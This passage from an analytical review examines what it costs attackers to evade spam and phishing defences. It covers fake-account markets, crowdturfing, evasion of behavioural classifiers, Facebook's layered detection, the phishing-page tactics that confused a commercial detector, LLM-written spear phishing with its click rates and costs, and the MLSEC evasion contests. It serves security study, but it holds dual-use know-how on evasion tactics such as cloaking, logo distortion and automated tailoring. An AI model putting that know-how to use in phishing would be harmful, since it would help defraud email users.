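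In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices also rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp users can see which country a number comes from, so anyone who wants to influence an election through those apps needs local numbers, while an account with a foreign number is enough on Facebook. The pattern fits the prediction that attackers spend more on evasion when success is worth more to them, although these buyers probably wanted votes more than money.

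Accounts that seem trustworthy cost far more. *SecuritySnack*, a survey of account sellers by the security company DomainTools, lists Google advertising accounts at £5 to €300. These are asking prices, and some listings may be scams, but they suggest buyers will pay a lot for an account they expect to pass fraud checks.

Governments have begun to target SIM farms. The United Kingdom passed a law against them in April 2025. Baldock (2026) reported in *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* that a mobile operator and the National Crime Agency had located and disrupted criminal farms in a trial. If such raids are effective, British verifications should cost more than the 10 cents they did in 2025.

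### Paid people instead of bots

Many of these checks look for software, so an attacker can avoid them by paying people to do the work instead. Wang, Christo Wilson and colleagues (*Serf and Turf*, 2012) called this "crowdturfing", a blend of crowdsourcing and astroturfing (advertising or propaganda disguised as spontaneous enthusiasm). Apruzzese and colleagues credit the cost-benefit claim to a different Wilson.

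Wang and colleagues collected the public records of two Chinese websites, Zhubajie and Sandaha, where customers offered money for small jobs such as reposting an advertisement on Weibo, a service similar to Twitter. Workers did the job from their own accounts and submitted a link or a screenshot. If the customer approved, the website paid the worker and kept 20% of the customer's money. Wang and colleagues write that customers spent more than $4 million in five years, though their totals for the two sites add up to about $3.2 million. Most accepted submissions paid 11 cents.

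Workers could solve CAPTCHAs, and their accounts looked ordinary. Most had about as many followers as accounts they followed, whereas automated spam accounts typically follow many people and have few followers. Only 2% of the workers' Weibo accounts were inaccessible when the researchers checked, presumably because Weibo had banned them.

Customers passed much of the risk of detection to the workers. In the researchers' test campaigns, which used terms close to the usual ones, a worker earned nothing if a spam detector deleted the post within 24 hours. This gave workers a good reason to protect their accounts' standing.

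In these tests the researchers advertised real shops on Weibo, in chat groups and on forums, for $45 per product. An iPhone dealer received 491 visits, or 9 cents each, and a seller of holidays in the Maldives received 218, or 21 cents each. Rented email delivery, at the price reported in Storm's time, would have cost about $2.60 for each visit to the pharmacy site. The gap is wide, although the comparison is crude because the products, countries and years differ.

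At 11 cents per post, human labour would have been far too expensive for Storm's bulk email, but it was affordable on Weibo because each post could reach thousands of followers. The iPhone dealer's 47 posts appeared in up to 197,000 timelines. The value of the resulting visits is less clear. On the day the holiday campaign started, the seller sold 11 trips to two customers, compared with four in the month before and none in the month after. The researchers thought their campaign had probably caused the sales, but with only two customers it could have been a coincidence.

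This trade seems to have moved to other paid-task websites when one became stricter. An earlier researcher estimated that 41% of tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in 2010 were related to spam. By October 2011, when Amazon was enforcing rules against such jobs, Wang and colleagues classed 12% of Mechanical Turk campaigns as crowdturfing, compared with between 70% and 95% of campaigns on four smaller American sites. The first Mechanical Turk figure is a share of tasks and the second is a share of campaigns, so the real fall may have been smaller.

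### Classifiers against workers who adapt

If workers' profiles look ordinary, a detector has to rely on their behaviour. In *Man vs. Machine*, Wang, Wang and colleagues compared 28,947 Weibo accounts that had taken paid tasks with the accounts of other users. Workers tended to post in quick bursts and at regular intervals, and their posts received few comments. The researchers trained several classifiers on 35 such features. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It was right about 95% of the time, and 99% for professionals who had completed more than 100 tasks. These professionals made up less than a tenth of the workers but did 90% of the work.

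Wang and colleagues then simulated what would happen if workers changed their behaviour. They replaced some of the recorded accounts' features with the median values for normal users and reran the classifiers. The results depended heavily on how much a worker knew.

| What the worker knows | Features changed | Workers who evade |
|---|---|---|
| The best changes for his or her own account | 1 | 20–50%, depending on the classifier |
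| The best changes for his or her own account | 5 | 99% |
| The best single recipe for all workers | 15 | 99% |
| Only how normal users behave | 15 | Up to 98%, against the weakest classifier |
| Nothing, so chooses at random | 15 | Under 40% |

A worker with perfect knowledge would need to change only a third as many features as workers who all used the same strategy. To find the best changes, a worker would have to know the classifier or test it, and the researchers thought testing would be far too expensive because it would take millions of profiles. Information about normal users is much easier to get, and even a small sample of public accounts gave an accurate enough picture of them. The classifier for professionals was easier to evade than the one for all workers because it relied on extreme behaviour to identify workers, so a modest change was often enough to avoid detection.

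No real worker tried to evade the classifiers, so these percentages are not forecasts. The simulation also treated every change as equally difficult, which matters a great deal for the cost-benefit rule. Persuading real people to comment on paid advertisements is much harder for a worker than waiting longer between posts, which takes some time.

In another simulation, the researchers changed only the features that were easy for workers to change, the timing of posts and the software used to send them. They applied these changes to all workers and retrained the classifiers on the new behaviour. The random forest then missed 4.2% of workers instead of 3.4%. If escaping detection was worth $10 to a worker (an invented figure), the higher chance of escaping would be worth 8 cents. So the easy changes would hardly have been worth making against a detector that its operator keeps up to date, and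 the more effective ones would have reduced the workers' income.

The websites that organised the work could also corrupt a detector's training data or restrict access to it. Wang and colleagues had trained their classifiers on the sites' public records, so a site could have added innocent people's accounts to those records. In a simulation with as many false entries as real ones, the random forest's false positive rate rose by more than ten percentage points. Zhubajie instead restricted access, and by late 2013 it had begun to show its records only to verified, active participants. This made training data harder to collect, but it had a drawback for the site, because open records helped to attract new workers.

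Networks can also use people as detectors. In *Social Turing Tests*, Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues showed real and fake profiles from Facebook and the Chinese network Renren to experts, students and paid workers. Almost none of them mistook a real profile for a fake. The paid workers missed more fakes than the experts, but very few fake profiles fooled every group. Human attention costs money for networks as well as for spammers, so a network would probably reserve it for accounts that software has already flagged as suspicious.

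### Facebook's four layers

Large networks combine many detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's owner, Meta, describe Facebook's spam defence as a funnel with four layers. The automation layer looks for bots and scripts, including those that visit without logging in. The access layer checks whether someone who wants to post obtained permission legitimately or is using, for example, a fake or hijacked account. The activity layer examines behaviour, such as whom an account contacts and how fast it acts. Only the application layer checks the content, for instance whether a picture contains nudity. Most research papers on evading spam detectors assume a single content classifier, which at Facebook is the last of the four layers.

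Friend requests can reveal fake accounts before they post spam. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) found that people on the social network Renren accepted only 26% of friend requests from fake accounts, compared with 79% of those from real users. (A Sybil is one of many fake identities controlled by one person.) A limit of 40 requests an hour would have caught about 70% of the fake accounts in the study's sample and no real users. Between August 2010 and February 2011, the study's detector led Renren to ban more than 100,000 accounts.

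Renren already required a CAPTCHA from anyone who sent 50 or more friend requests in a day, and the researchers thought this explained why fake accounts seemed to stop at about that number. If so, the attackers preferred reaching fewer people to paying for solved CAPTCHAs. Many detectors look for clusters of fake accounts that befriend each other, but over 70% of Renren's fakes had no links to other fakes. This evasion was probably unintentional, since their operators were targeting popular users, who are more willing to accept strangers.

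#### How layers change the attacker's sums

Suppose that each of four layers lets through half of a spammer's attempts and that the layers are independent, meaning that getting past one says nothing about the chance of getting past the next. The overall pass rate is then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%.

The spammer needs 16 attempts for each success instead of two, and so loses 15 accounts instead of one. At 4 cents an account, the losses per success rise from 4 cents to 60.

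Layers also make partial evasion less valuable. In a hypothetical case, a spammer makes 1,000 attempts, earns 96 cents from each success and loses a 4-cent account with each failure. The spammer can pay $200 per layer for a method that defeats that layer completely.

| Layers defeated | Pass rate | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | $22.50 |
| 1 | 12.5% | −$115 |
| 2 | 25% | −$190 |
| 3 | 50% | −$140 |
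| 4 | 100% | $160 |

A spammer would profit most by defeating all four layers, but one who starts by defeating a single layer will lose money and may well give up. If there were only one layer and it stopped half the attempts, spending the same $200 to defeat it would raise the profit from $460 to $760. So an attacker facing four layers may have good reason to spend nothing on evading a content classifier, even one that is easy to fool, because the other three would still stop most of the spam.

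#### Why the layers may not be independent

The figure of 6.25% is too low if the same attempts tend to get through every layer. Suppose half of the attempts come from crude bots, which each layer lets through 10% of the time, and half from careful operators, whom each layer lets through 90% of the time. Each layer on its own still lets through half of all attempts, but four layers together let through about 33%, almost all from the careful operators. Paid workers are a realistic example. They are not bots, they use established accounts and they behave much like other users, so a spammer who pays for them gets through several layers for a single expense.

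Dependence between layers can also help the defender. Facebook's layers share information, so if the access layer finds an account suspicious but is not certain enough to block it, the activity layer may allow that account fewer actions. If the first layer passed half of all attempts and each of the three later layers passed only 40% of what reached it, 3.2% of attempts would get through all four. Apruzzese and colleagues do not publish Facebook's actual rates, so it is unclear whether dependence helps the defender or the attacker more.

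### Learning without feedback

A spammer blocked by Facebook usually cannot tell which layer of its defences was responsible. Facebook may ban the user, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA or wait and see, and identical attempts can have different outcomes for reasons outside the spammer's control. This makes it harder for spammers to find out whether a new trick works.

In the four-layer example, a spammer who defeats one layer raises the pass rate from 6.25% to 12.5%. Even someone who knows the old rate exactly would need around 150 attempts to detect the change reliably. If Facebook revealed which layer had blocked each attempt, ten attempts that reached the defeated layer would be enough. That would take ten attempts in total for the first layer and about 80 for the last, because only one attempt in eight gets that far.

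At 4 cents per account, 150 attempts cost about $6, so hidden feedback is only a small financial obstacle where accounts are cheap. At WhatsApp's average verification price, the same test would cost about $150. Delay may be a bigger obstacle than cost. The automation layer stops anyone who tests many variants in quick succession, and if Facebook waits before it reacts, a spammer can mistake a failure for a success and build a campaign on it. Facebook can also change its detectors in the meantime.

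Merchants who sold Twitter accounts also did not know what had caused the mass closures of 2013. One of them told the researchers that every seller had lost their stock, adding, "Don't know what twitter has done".

### How much still gets through

Apruzzese and colleagues caution that complex systems have limits, and plenty of evidence shows that attackers still get past them. The Cambridge team's success rate of over 90% with one vendor shows that Facebook's phone check stops few people who buy the right kind of number, though accounts must still survive other checks after registration. Vendors also had millions of verifications in stock for the United States and the United Kingdom alone. Buyers would probably not sustain such a market if networks closed nearly all the accounts before they became useful.

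Figures from the platforms are harder to interpret. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Meta, Starlink and Microsoft team up with the FBI* that a joint operation had deleted more than 1.4 million accounts linked to scam networks. Those accounts had all got past registration, but some may have been hijacked from real people. The total also cannot be used to calculate a pass rate, because it leaves out accounts that detectors had already stopped and those that nobody has found.

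Estimates of the share of fake accounts depend on what counts as fake. In 2012 Facebook said that up to 83 million of its accounts, about 9% of its users, might be fake. Thomas and colleagues, citing a news report on the same announcement, give the share of fraudulent accounts as 1.5%. The 9% figure included duplicates, such as a second account that someone keeps for work.

The number of deleted accounts is an ambiguous measure of progress, because it rises both when detectors improve and when attackers register more accounts. Regular test purchases of fake accounts are more informative. If the price of a working account rises, either accounts have become harder to make or more people want them, and comparing it with prices for accounts on other platforms can help tell which.

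## Phishing pages that confuse commercial detectors

Many phishing pages imitate a well-known company's login page. Some detectors compare a picture of each page with pictures of real companies' sites and suspect phishing when the page closely resembles a site but isn't part of it. To evade these detectors, a phishing page has to look like the real one to people but not to the software. Apruzzese and colleagues examined pages that had confused a commercial detector to learn how phishers do this.

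They were looking for adversarial examples, altered inputs that a model misclassifies even though it classified the originals correctly. Researchers often produce these with gradient-based attacks. For an image, the gradient lists how much the model's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker uses it to shift every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the score. Each shift may be too small to see, but the effects add up over hundreds of thousands of pixels. To compute a gradient, the attacker needs the model's internal numbers or a substitute model that behaves similarly.

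Public records contained few traces of such attacks. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, but when Apruzzese and colleagues searched it, they got only two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then asked a large security company what its analysts were seeing.

### A hundred pages from July 2022

The company's detector combined several image classifiers, which recognised logos, compared the page's appearance with that of real sites and looked for forms for entering data. Together they produced a score for how likely the page was to be phishing. The detector decided clear cases automatically and passed uncertain ones to human analysts, whose answers helped improve it.

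The researchers limited their search to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100, after viewing about 4,600. They discarded the rest as merely unlike anything in the detector's training data, for instance because a company had a new logo or, like Netflix, kept changing its background. If the second half was similar, the whole set contained about 200 candidates.

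The researchers then sorted the 100 pages by tactic. Many pages used more than one, so the counts add up to 147.

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping forms or a grid of images | 10 |
| Patterns in the background | 8 |
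| Disguised login wording, such as a misspelt "password" | 6 |
| Masking part of the page | 3 |

Most of these tactics interfere with the company's name or logo. The detector reads the name with optical character recognition, software that turns pictures of letters into text. Blurring, stretching or cropping the name makes the software misread it. A person still recognises a slightly blurred logo, but the detector loses one of its best clues to which company the page imitates. Phishers have used tricks against text recognition for decades.

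The detector cannot block every page it fails to recognise, because most legitimate websites look nothing like those of the companies on its list. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra et al., 2023) describes how a similar detector handles this at a security company it calls Sigma. If a page strongly resembles a known company's site, the detector labels it phishing. If the resemblance is weak, the detector treats the page as the harmless site of an unknown business, and if it is in between, the page goes to an analyst. A phisher can therefore avoid an automatic phishing label by making the imitation a little worse.

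At Sigma, the detector did not block pages in the middle band, so users could open them. Even if an analyst later recognises such a page as phishing, the delay can help the attacker. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 finding that a typical phishing attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last, and that defenders identified it nine hours after the first visit.

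Apruzzese and colleagues said only that the detector was uncertain about the inputs counted in the July 2022 figure, and they did not report how many were phishing. Later papers make the figure sound worse. Draganovic and colleagues write of over 9,000 "evasions" in one month, and another follow-up study calls the inputs false negatives.

### Whether anyone computed a gradient

Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that phishers do try to evade image classifiers, sometimes successfully, but probably don't use gradients. The changes the researchers found were crude, and phishers who can succeed with a blurred logo have little reason to try anything harder. Phishers also get very little feedback. To learn whether the detector caught a page, they would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit the page and wait to see whether it was blocklisted.

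They add that they cannot prove it, because a strange-looking logo could come from a calculation or an educated guess, and the image alone is not enough to tell which. Digital forensics might one day help, but for now they could only be certain by asking the attacker. They call this a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that nobody can realistically supply.

Using this study as evidence for the cost-benefit rule is also somewhat circular. The researchers find it "sensible to conclude" that an attacker would prefer cheap methods to ones that need more computation, which is already an assumption about how attackers weigh costs. They did not observe what any phisher spent. If Berlin of Sophos is right that computation is the cheap part, the main obstacle to using gradients would be getting a suitable model and building a reliable tool around it.

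The sample could also have missed gradient-based attacks. The researchers picked out suspicious pages by eye, but other studies have fooled logo detectors with changes that people can't see. And the sample included only pages whose detector scores fell in the uncertain middle band. If a phisher had computed an effective disguise, the detector would have given the page a low score and let it through without sending it to an analyst. The middle band would probably contain tricks that only partly work, regardless of what else phishers were using.

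Some of the 100 pages may not have involved deliberate evasion either. A phisher can blur or stretch a logo by copying it carelessly, and Draganovic and colleagues thought most of the middle-band pages they received from Sigma were poorly made. A pattern placed behind a logo is less likely to result from carelessness.

The counts are also weak evidence of how well each tactic works, because the study did not check how often the same tactics appeared on pages that the detector caught. If the detector caught 95% of pages with a blurred logo and 95% of pages without one, blurring would be useless, but blurred logos would still appear among the uncertain pages. The study therefore does not provide q0 or q1, the pass rates without and with evasion. It is still good evidence that a page can confuse a commercial detector without any advanced mathematics.

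### Emails that passed every filter

Boulila and colleagues studied some complete misses, which the July 2022 sample lacks. They worked with five companies in and around the travel industry that together received more than 60 million emails a month. Filters removed 17% of these, and employees reported about 14,000 of the rest as suspicious each month. Over ten months, the researchers collected 1,551 reported emails that analysts had confirmed as malicious.

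Most of these pages came from small, carefully prepared campaigns. Many phishers had registered their web addresses and obtained security certificates weeks in advance, because filters are more likely to flag new sites. As with the merchants who let Twitter accounts age, this mainly required waiting. Some phishers put the link in a QR code so that the victim would open it on a personal phone, outside the company's defences.

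Many of the pages also used cloaking, showing a harmless page to visitors that seemed to be security software and the phishing page to everyone else. Cloaking defeats even a perfect image classifier, because the classifier correctly labels the harmless page it receives. Some phishers told the two kinds of visitor apart with existing bot-detection services and free software instead of developing their own method. Phishers share much of their other software too. Boulila and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of 20,871 phishing kits, ready-made packages for setting up phishing sites, in which 90% of the kits shared at least 90% of their code with other kits. A trick that one developer adds to a kit can therefore spread to many phishers, each of whom bears only a small part of the fixed cost of developing it.

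These phishers seem to have put more effort into evasion than the July 2022 pages suggest, but they aimed much of it at parts of the defence other than the classifier. That fits the cost-benefit rule, though nobody recorded what the phishers had spent. The sample also leaves out every email that fooled both the filters and the employees.

### Disguises that put victims off

The rule so far assumes that evasion changes the pass rate but not v, the value per pass. This may be wrong for a phishing page, since a change that confuses the detector can also make people suspicious. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* by asking 470 Americans to judge screenshots of real and fake pages. Half saw ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw pages from the July 2022 sample and pages that the researchers had altered to evade a detector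 they had trained.

| Type of phishing page | Recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| From the July 2022 sample | 63% |
| Altered by the researchers: typos | 85% |
| Altered by the researchers: three other changes | 50–56% |

If these rates held for real victims, ordinary pages would fool 49% of visitors and the July 2022 pages 37%, so the value per pass would be about a quarter lower. When a blocked page costs the phisher nothing, evasion then pays only if

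N(q1 · v1 − q0 · v0) > E,

where v0 is the value per pass without evasion and v1 the value with it. With v1 a quarter below v0, the phisher needs about a third more pages to get through just to earn the same as before. If 30% of ordinary pages pass, about 40% of the disguised ones would have to. Typos would be far worse, since the pass rate would have to more than triple.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the phishers. The ordinary pages came from a dataset published in 2018 and covered 15 companies, while the July 2022 pages covered eight, so people may have recognized the newer pages as phishing for reasons other than the disguise. The participants also knew that they were looking for phishing. Draganovic and colleagues, who did not tell their 126 participants to look for phishing, found that some evasive pages fooled almost everyone while others fooled few people. In Yuan and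 colleagues' test, three of the four artificial changes got past the detector without making people noticeably more suspicious. Phishers can thus avoid the loss in value if they choose the right disguise, but they may need trial and error to find it.

### Tailored attacks at mass-market prices

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could change several terms of the rule. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that attackers used to have to choose between sending the same crude attack to millions of people and preparing a convincing one for a single valuable target. Tailoring attacks took too much human work to do on a large scale. That work is part of e, the cost of each additional attempt. If a language model does the tailoring, e falls to a few cents and attackers can afford to tailor attacks to large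 numbers of people.

Carlini and colleagues expect language models to lower the fixed cost of an attack too, which would make small groups of victims worth attacking. Attackers now concentrate on popular software because someone who spends $1,000 finding a flaw in a program with a few hundred users will probably lose money. The researchers also had a language model imitate the login pages of devices on a local network, which nobody would bother to do by hand for one household. They expected the fake pages to be hard to detect because they would share no pattern, but did not test them against a detector.

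Some of these attacks were still too expensive when the researchers tried them. They paid $270 for a model to examine 200 little-used browser extensions, and it found three serious flaws, or $90 per flaw. They did not think a flaw in a program with so few users would be worth that much to a criminal. But they expected prices to keep falling, and the models they used are now well behind the best. On one task, finding passwords in old emails, a small model already did better than the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of the price.

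#### Two experiments with tailored emails

Tailored phishing emails are the best-measured case. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent test emails to 101 people, mostly recruited around universities. Their software researched each person online, wrote a profile and composed an email to match. Of the people who received these emails, 54% clicked on the link, the same as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Researching and writing an email by hand took about 34 minutes, which would cost $3.10 at the average Russian wage the researchers used for comparison, while the software cost about four cents per email.

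These click rates are rough because each group had only about 25 people. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger test, a phishing exercise that included 7,741 employees of a German university.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
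| Generic, written by a language model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by a language model | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

These rates are lower than in the first experiment, probably in part because the university had warned its employees that an exercise was coming. The researchers also used smaller models that they could run on their own computers.

Czybik and colleagues sent generic emails to 600 people who had public information online, and the click rate in these groups averaged just under 6%. Tailored emails, which only people with such information could receive, raised the rate by a factor of about 1.8. The researchers write that tailoring almost tripled the rate, but their comparison overstates the effect because most people who received generic emails had no public information online.

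The person who tailored emails by hand got more than twice as many clicks per email as the language model, but spent seven minutes on each email. At the same Russian wage, that comes to 64 cents an email, or about $2.60 per click. The language model cost less than three cents an email, or about 29 cents per click. The model therefore gets a phisher more clicks for the money, though one who is after a particular executive may still do better by hand.

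Other estimates of the cost per email range from 0.2–0.4 cents in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) to one cent in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023). Some cover only the writing and others include the search for information, so they don't show a trend. At any of these prices, the model costs far less than half an hour of human work.

#### How many victims a phisher needs

Heiding and colleagues also estimated when such a tool would pay for itself. They assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payoff of $136, so each email earns an average of $1.72 at a click rate of 54%. They estimated that each email costs five cents for computing and sending, plus nine cents for a minute of the phisher's time. With their estimated development cost of $16,120, the phisher has to reach about 10,200 people to break even.

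The result depends on numbers that nobody has measured for phishing. The 2.35% rate is typical of legitimate online marketing. At 0.6%, the lowest rate for any industry, the phisher would need about 54,000 targets to break even. The click rate matters just as much. If it were 10%, roughly the rate in the German experiment, the phisher would need about 90,000 targets instead of 10,200. If filters also stopped half of the emails, that number would rise to about 870,000, or 150,000 if the phisher didn't spend a minute on each email. Filters can therefore still make tailored phishing unprofitable for a small operator, even when the emails cost almost nothing.

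#### What happens to the pass rate

Neither experiment measured how much a language model improves the pass rate. Czybik and colleagues arranged for the university's spam filter to let their emails through. When they tested the filter without this exemption, it flagged only one of 3,949 emails. This is alarming, but it does not show that tailoring helped, because the filter might have passed generic emails it had never seen before just as easily.

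Novelty seems to help phishing emails get past filters. Heiding and colleagues first took their ordinary phishing email from spam in their own inboxes, and many email programs blocked it, often because people had already reported the same text or links. The researchers had to reword it until it got through. A language model can write a new text for every recipient, but Storm's templates already did that in 2008. The newer advantage is that each version can also make sense to its reader, which raises v more clearly than it raises the pass rate.

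Even when a phisher varies the text, other features of the emails can give them away. Filters also distrust domains that send too many emails, and Heiding and colleagues budgeted one cent per email for new domains, a quarter of what they spent on the language model. In the German experiment, the senders' names would have been enough to identify the whole campaign once somebody noticed them. A phisher with a thousand different texts and five senders may therefore lose the whole campaign at once, which limits N, the number of attempts for which a trick works.

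Language models may slightly reduce L, the loss when caught. Someone who uses a commercial chatbot leaves records with the company that runs it and can lose the account. Czybik and colleagues assumed that a phisher would avoid this by running a freely available model privately, as they did. The German results suggest that this lowers quality somewhat, since ChatGPT produced better profiles than the private models in a small trial.

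These experiments measured what phishers could do, not what they are doing. A live campaign raises the same problem of proof as the pages from July 2022, because either a language model or a patient person could write a fluent, well-informed email. Either could explain the small, well-prepared campaigns that Boulila and colleagues found. A rise in such campaigns as models become cheaper would be better evidence of language model use, particularly if the rise was largest among victims who had not been worth the effort before.

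#### Language models as detectors

Defenders can use the same technology. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, to assess how suspicious 363 phishing emails were, and it detected 97% of them. It detected all nine that human experts had written but only 81% of a set of everyday phishing emails, which the researchers had expected to be easier. In a smaller test, models did much better when asked directly whether an email was suspicious than when asked about its purpose.

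The model wrongly flagged none of the legitimate emails, but there were only 18. With a sample that small, the true false positive rate could be as high as 15%. Even at a rate of 1%, a provider that handles 600,000 legitimate emails a day would lose 6,000, so the test doesn't establish whether the model could work as a filter on its own.

The defender also has to check far more emails than any one phisher sends. If checking an email cost a fifth of a cent, the low end of the estimates for writing one, the five companies in Boulila and colleagues' study would pay about $120,000 a month to have a model read all their incoming mail. They could save most of this by running cheaper filters first and using the model only on doubtful emails, but the emails that cause the most trouble do not look doubtful.

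Czybik and colleagues therefore recommend measures that work even after somebody has clicked. If a login requires a second proof of identity, a stolen password is not enough by itself, and if each employee can open only the files they need, a hijacked account is worth less. Like the closure of the pharmacies' merchant accounts, these measures reduce the value per pass, regardless of who or what wrote the email.

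## Two tests of how much effort evasion takes

The evasion cost, E, is the hardest term in the rule to measure in the field. Researchers can count blurred logos on phishing pages, but they cannot see how long a phisher spent blurring them. A contest in 2021 and an experiment published in 2016 are a partial substitute for field measurements, because the organisers recorded people's attempts to get phishing pages or spam past a detector.

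### A contest with ten pages and seven detectors

The anti-phishing track of the 2021 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) gave contestants ten phishing pages and 42 days to get them past seven detectors. Contestants could rewrite a page's code but had to keep its appearance identical. They could query the detectors by sending them any page, and each detector returned a probability that the page was phishing. A page earned one point for each detector that gave it a probability below 0.1, so the maximum was 70. If teams tied, the one that had made fewer queries ranked higher.

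Four of the nine entrants scored 70. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the dates of their submissions from the organisers.

| Place | Team | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two people | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | Unknown | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | One person | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | Unknown | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting its queries. By that measure, the winners' attack took the least effort, with 47% fewer queries than the third-placed contestant's and 97% fewer than the fourth-placed team's. But the third-placed contestant, working alone, finished a month before the winners. The fourth-placed team probably automated most of its queries, which may have taken very little human work.

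Apruzzese and colleagues write that the winners needed eight times as much time as the third-placed contestant. Comparing two people working for 42 days with one person working for 12 gives a factor of seven, and this assumes that everybody worked from the opening day until their last submission. If work is counted from their first submission, the factor is about three. The winners, who worked for the security company Kaspersky, say they planned their attack after noticing that the leader had needed only 343 queries. That score became public on day 41, so if their account were exact, they would have done most of the work in about a day. Apruzzese and colleagues find this hard to believe, since the winners had made a submission ten days earlier. The contest shows that query counts are a poor measure of effort, but the effort behind the winning attack is unknown because nobody recorded the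 hours.

*MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), from CUJO AI, the company that supplied the detectors, gives a better estimate. The company's own testers, who had some knowledge of how the system worked, needed about 5,000 queries and "a few days of intense effort" to reach the maximum score. The organisers also expected that a trick which fooled a detector on one page would usually work on the others. The work is therefore mostly a fixed cost, F in the rule. If it took three eight-hour days at an invented wage of $20 an hour, it would cost $480, or 48 cents per page for a phisher with a thousand pages.

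The contest was easier than real phishing in that contestants got a numerical answer to every query, while phishers learn very little from a commercial detector. Kaspersky's team also noted that real detectors do not rely on a page's code alone. But phishers, unlike the contestants, don't have to keep every pixel of a page the same.

### What queries are worth

Both queries and working time belong in E. If an attacker works h hours at a wage of w and makes k queries that cost p each, then

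E = w · h + p · k.

Suppose an hour of work costs $20 and a query costs one cent. The winners made 288 fewer queries than the third-placed contestant, which would have saved them $2.88. If saving those queries took more than nine minutes of extra work, their attack was the more expensive of the two. They made 9,662 fewer queries than the fourth-placed team, which would have saved them $96.62, or just under five hours of work.

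The answer changes if each query uses up something valuable. If every query required a newly verified account that cost a dollar, those 9,662 queries would cost as much as 483 hours of work, and it would make sense to think hard before each one. Queries can also attract attention. At Facebook, for example, one layer of the spam defence looks for rapid automated attempts. How much an attacker should rely on thought rather than trial and error therefore depends on the detector.

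The same problem affects comparisons between people and software. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who changed words in a text to fool a classifier needed 10.9 queries on average to succeed, while some automated attacks used thousands. The researchers inferred that people are considerably more efficient. But if a person spends a minute on each query, those 10.9 queries cost about $3.60 in wages, enough for 3,600 automated queries at a tenth of a cent each.

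The contest's rules made queries seem more important than they would be to many attackers. Kaspersky's team considered training copies of the detectors to practise on, which takes many queries but perhaps less human work. They dropped the idea because it would have lost them the tie-break. The public leaderboard also showed everyone from day 12 that a perfect score was possible with 608 queries, and Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that anyone would have got down to 343 or 320 without that target to beat.

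The organisers stopped counting queries the following year. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) reports 78,214 requests to the phishing detectors and says that the winner did not make the most. It is hard to tell whether the new rule changed anyone's behaviour, because one entrant made 110,222 of the roughly 123,000 queries in 2021. That entrant finished last, with three points. Another stopped after 98 queries, with four points.

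### Old tricks and calculated ones

The organisers had also retrained their detectors for 2022. Gao, Ampel and Samtani (2024) report in *Evading Anti-Phishing Models* that the kind of disguise that had won in 2021, with a perfect 70 out of 70, scored 20 out of 80 when they entered it in 2022. They designed a different disguise, which scored 46 and took third place. It would have scored more if some of the pages had kept their original appearance.

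Gao and colleagues concluded that an attacker needs only minor adjustments to evade a retrained detector. Their result only partly supports this, because they still missed more than 40% of the points and do not say how long the new disguise took. The main implication for the rule is that an attacker has to repeat part of the initial work each time the detector changes.

A second Kaspersky team, which entered the malware track in 2021, tried the kind of calculation that phishers seem to avoid. It trained its own model, used gradients to work out how to alter malicious files, and found that the altered files evaded several other models it had trained. Five of the six detectors in the contest still caught them, and the sixth was so poor that almost any change to a file evaded it. The team then used its knowledge of how programs are built to alter the files. This worked better against the detectors,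 but some of the altered files failed the contest's check that they still behaved like the originals, and the team finished sixth.

In the 2020 malware contest, the winners evaded every detector by hiding each malicious program inside another, a simple and known technique. These cases fit the view of Berlin of Sophos that the calculation is the easy part. But they are only a few entries in contests where the detectors had known weaknesses, so they don't show how well gradients would work for an attacker with a good copy of the target.

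### Paid volunteers against a spam filter

The contestants were mostly security enthusiasts with more expertise than the average phisher. In *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) studied people with no special training. They would have preferred spammers but could not find enough, so they hired 265 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The site's history of spam jobs makes it a more reasonable choice.

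Each participant received one of ten spam or phishing emails and had 20 attempts to edit it so that it got past a filter. A blocked attempt scored zero. An attempt that passed scored

100 · e^(−1.5c),

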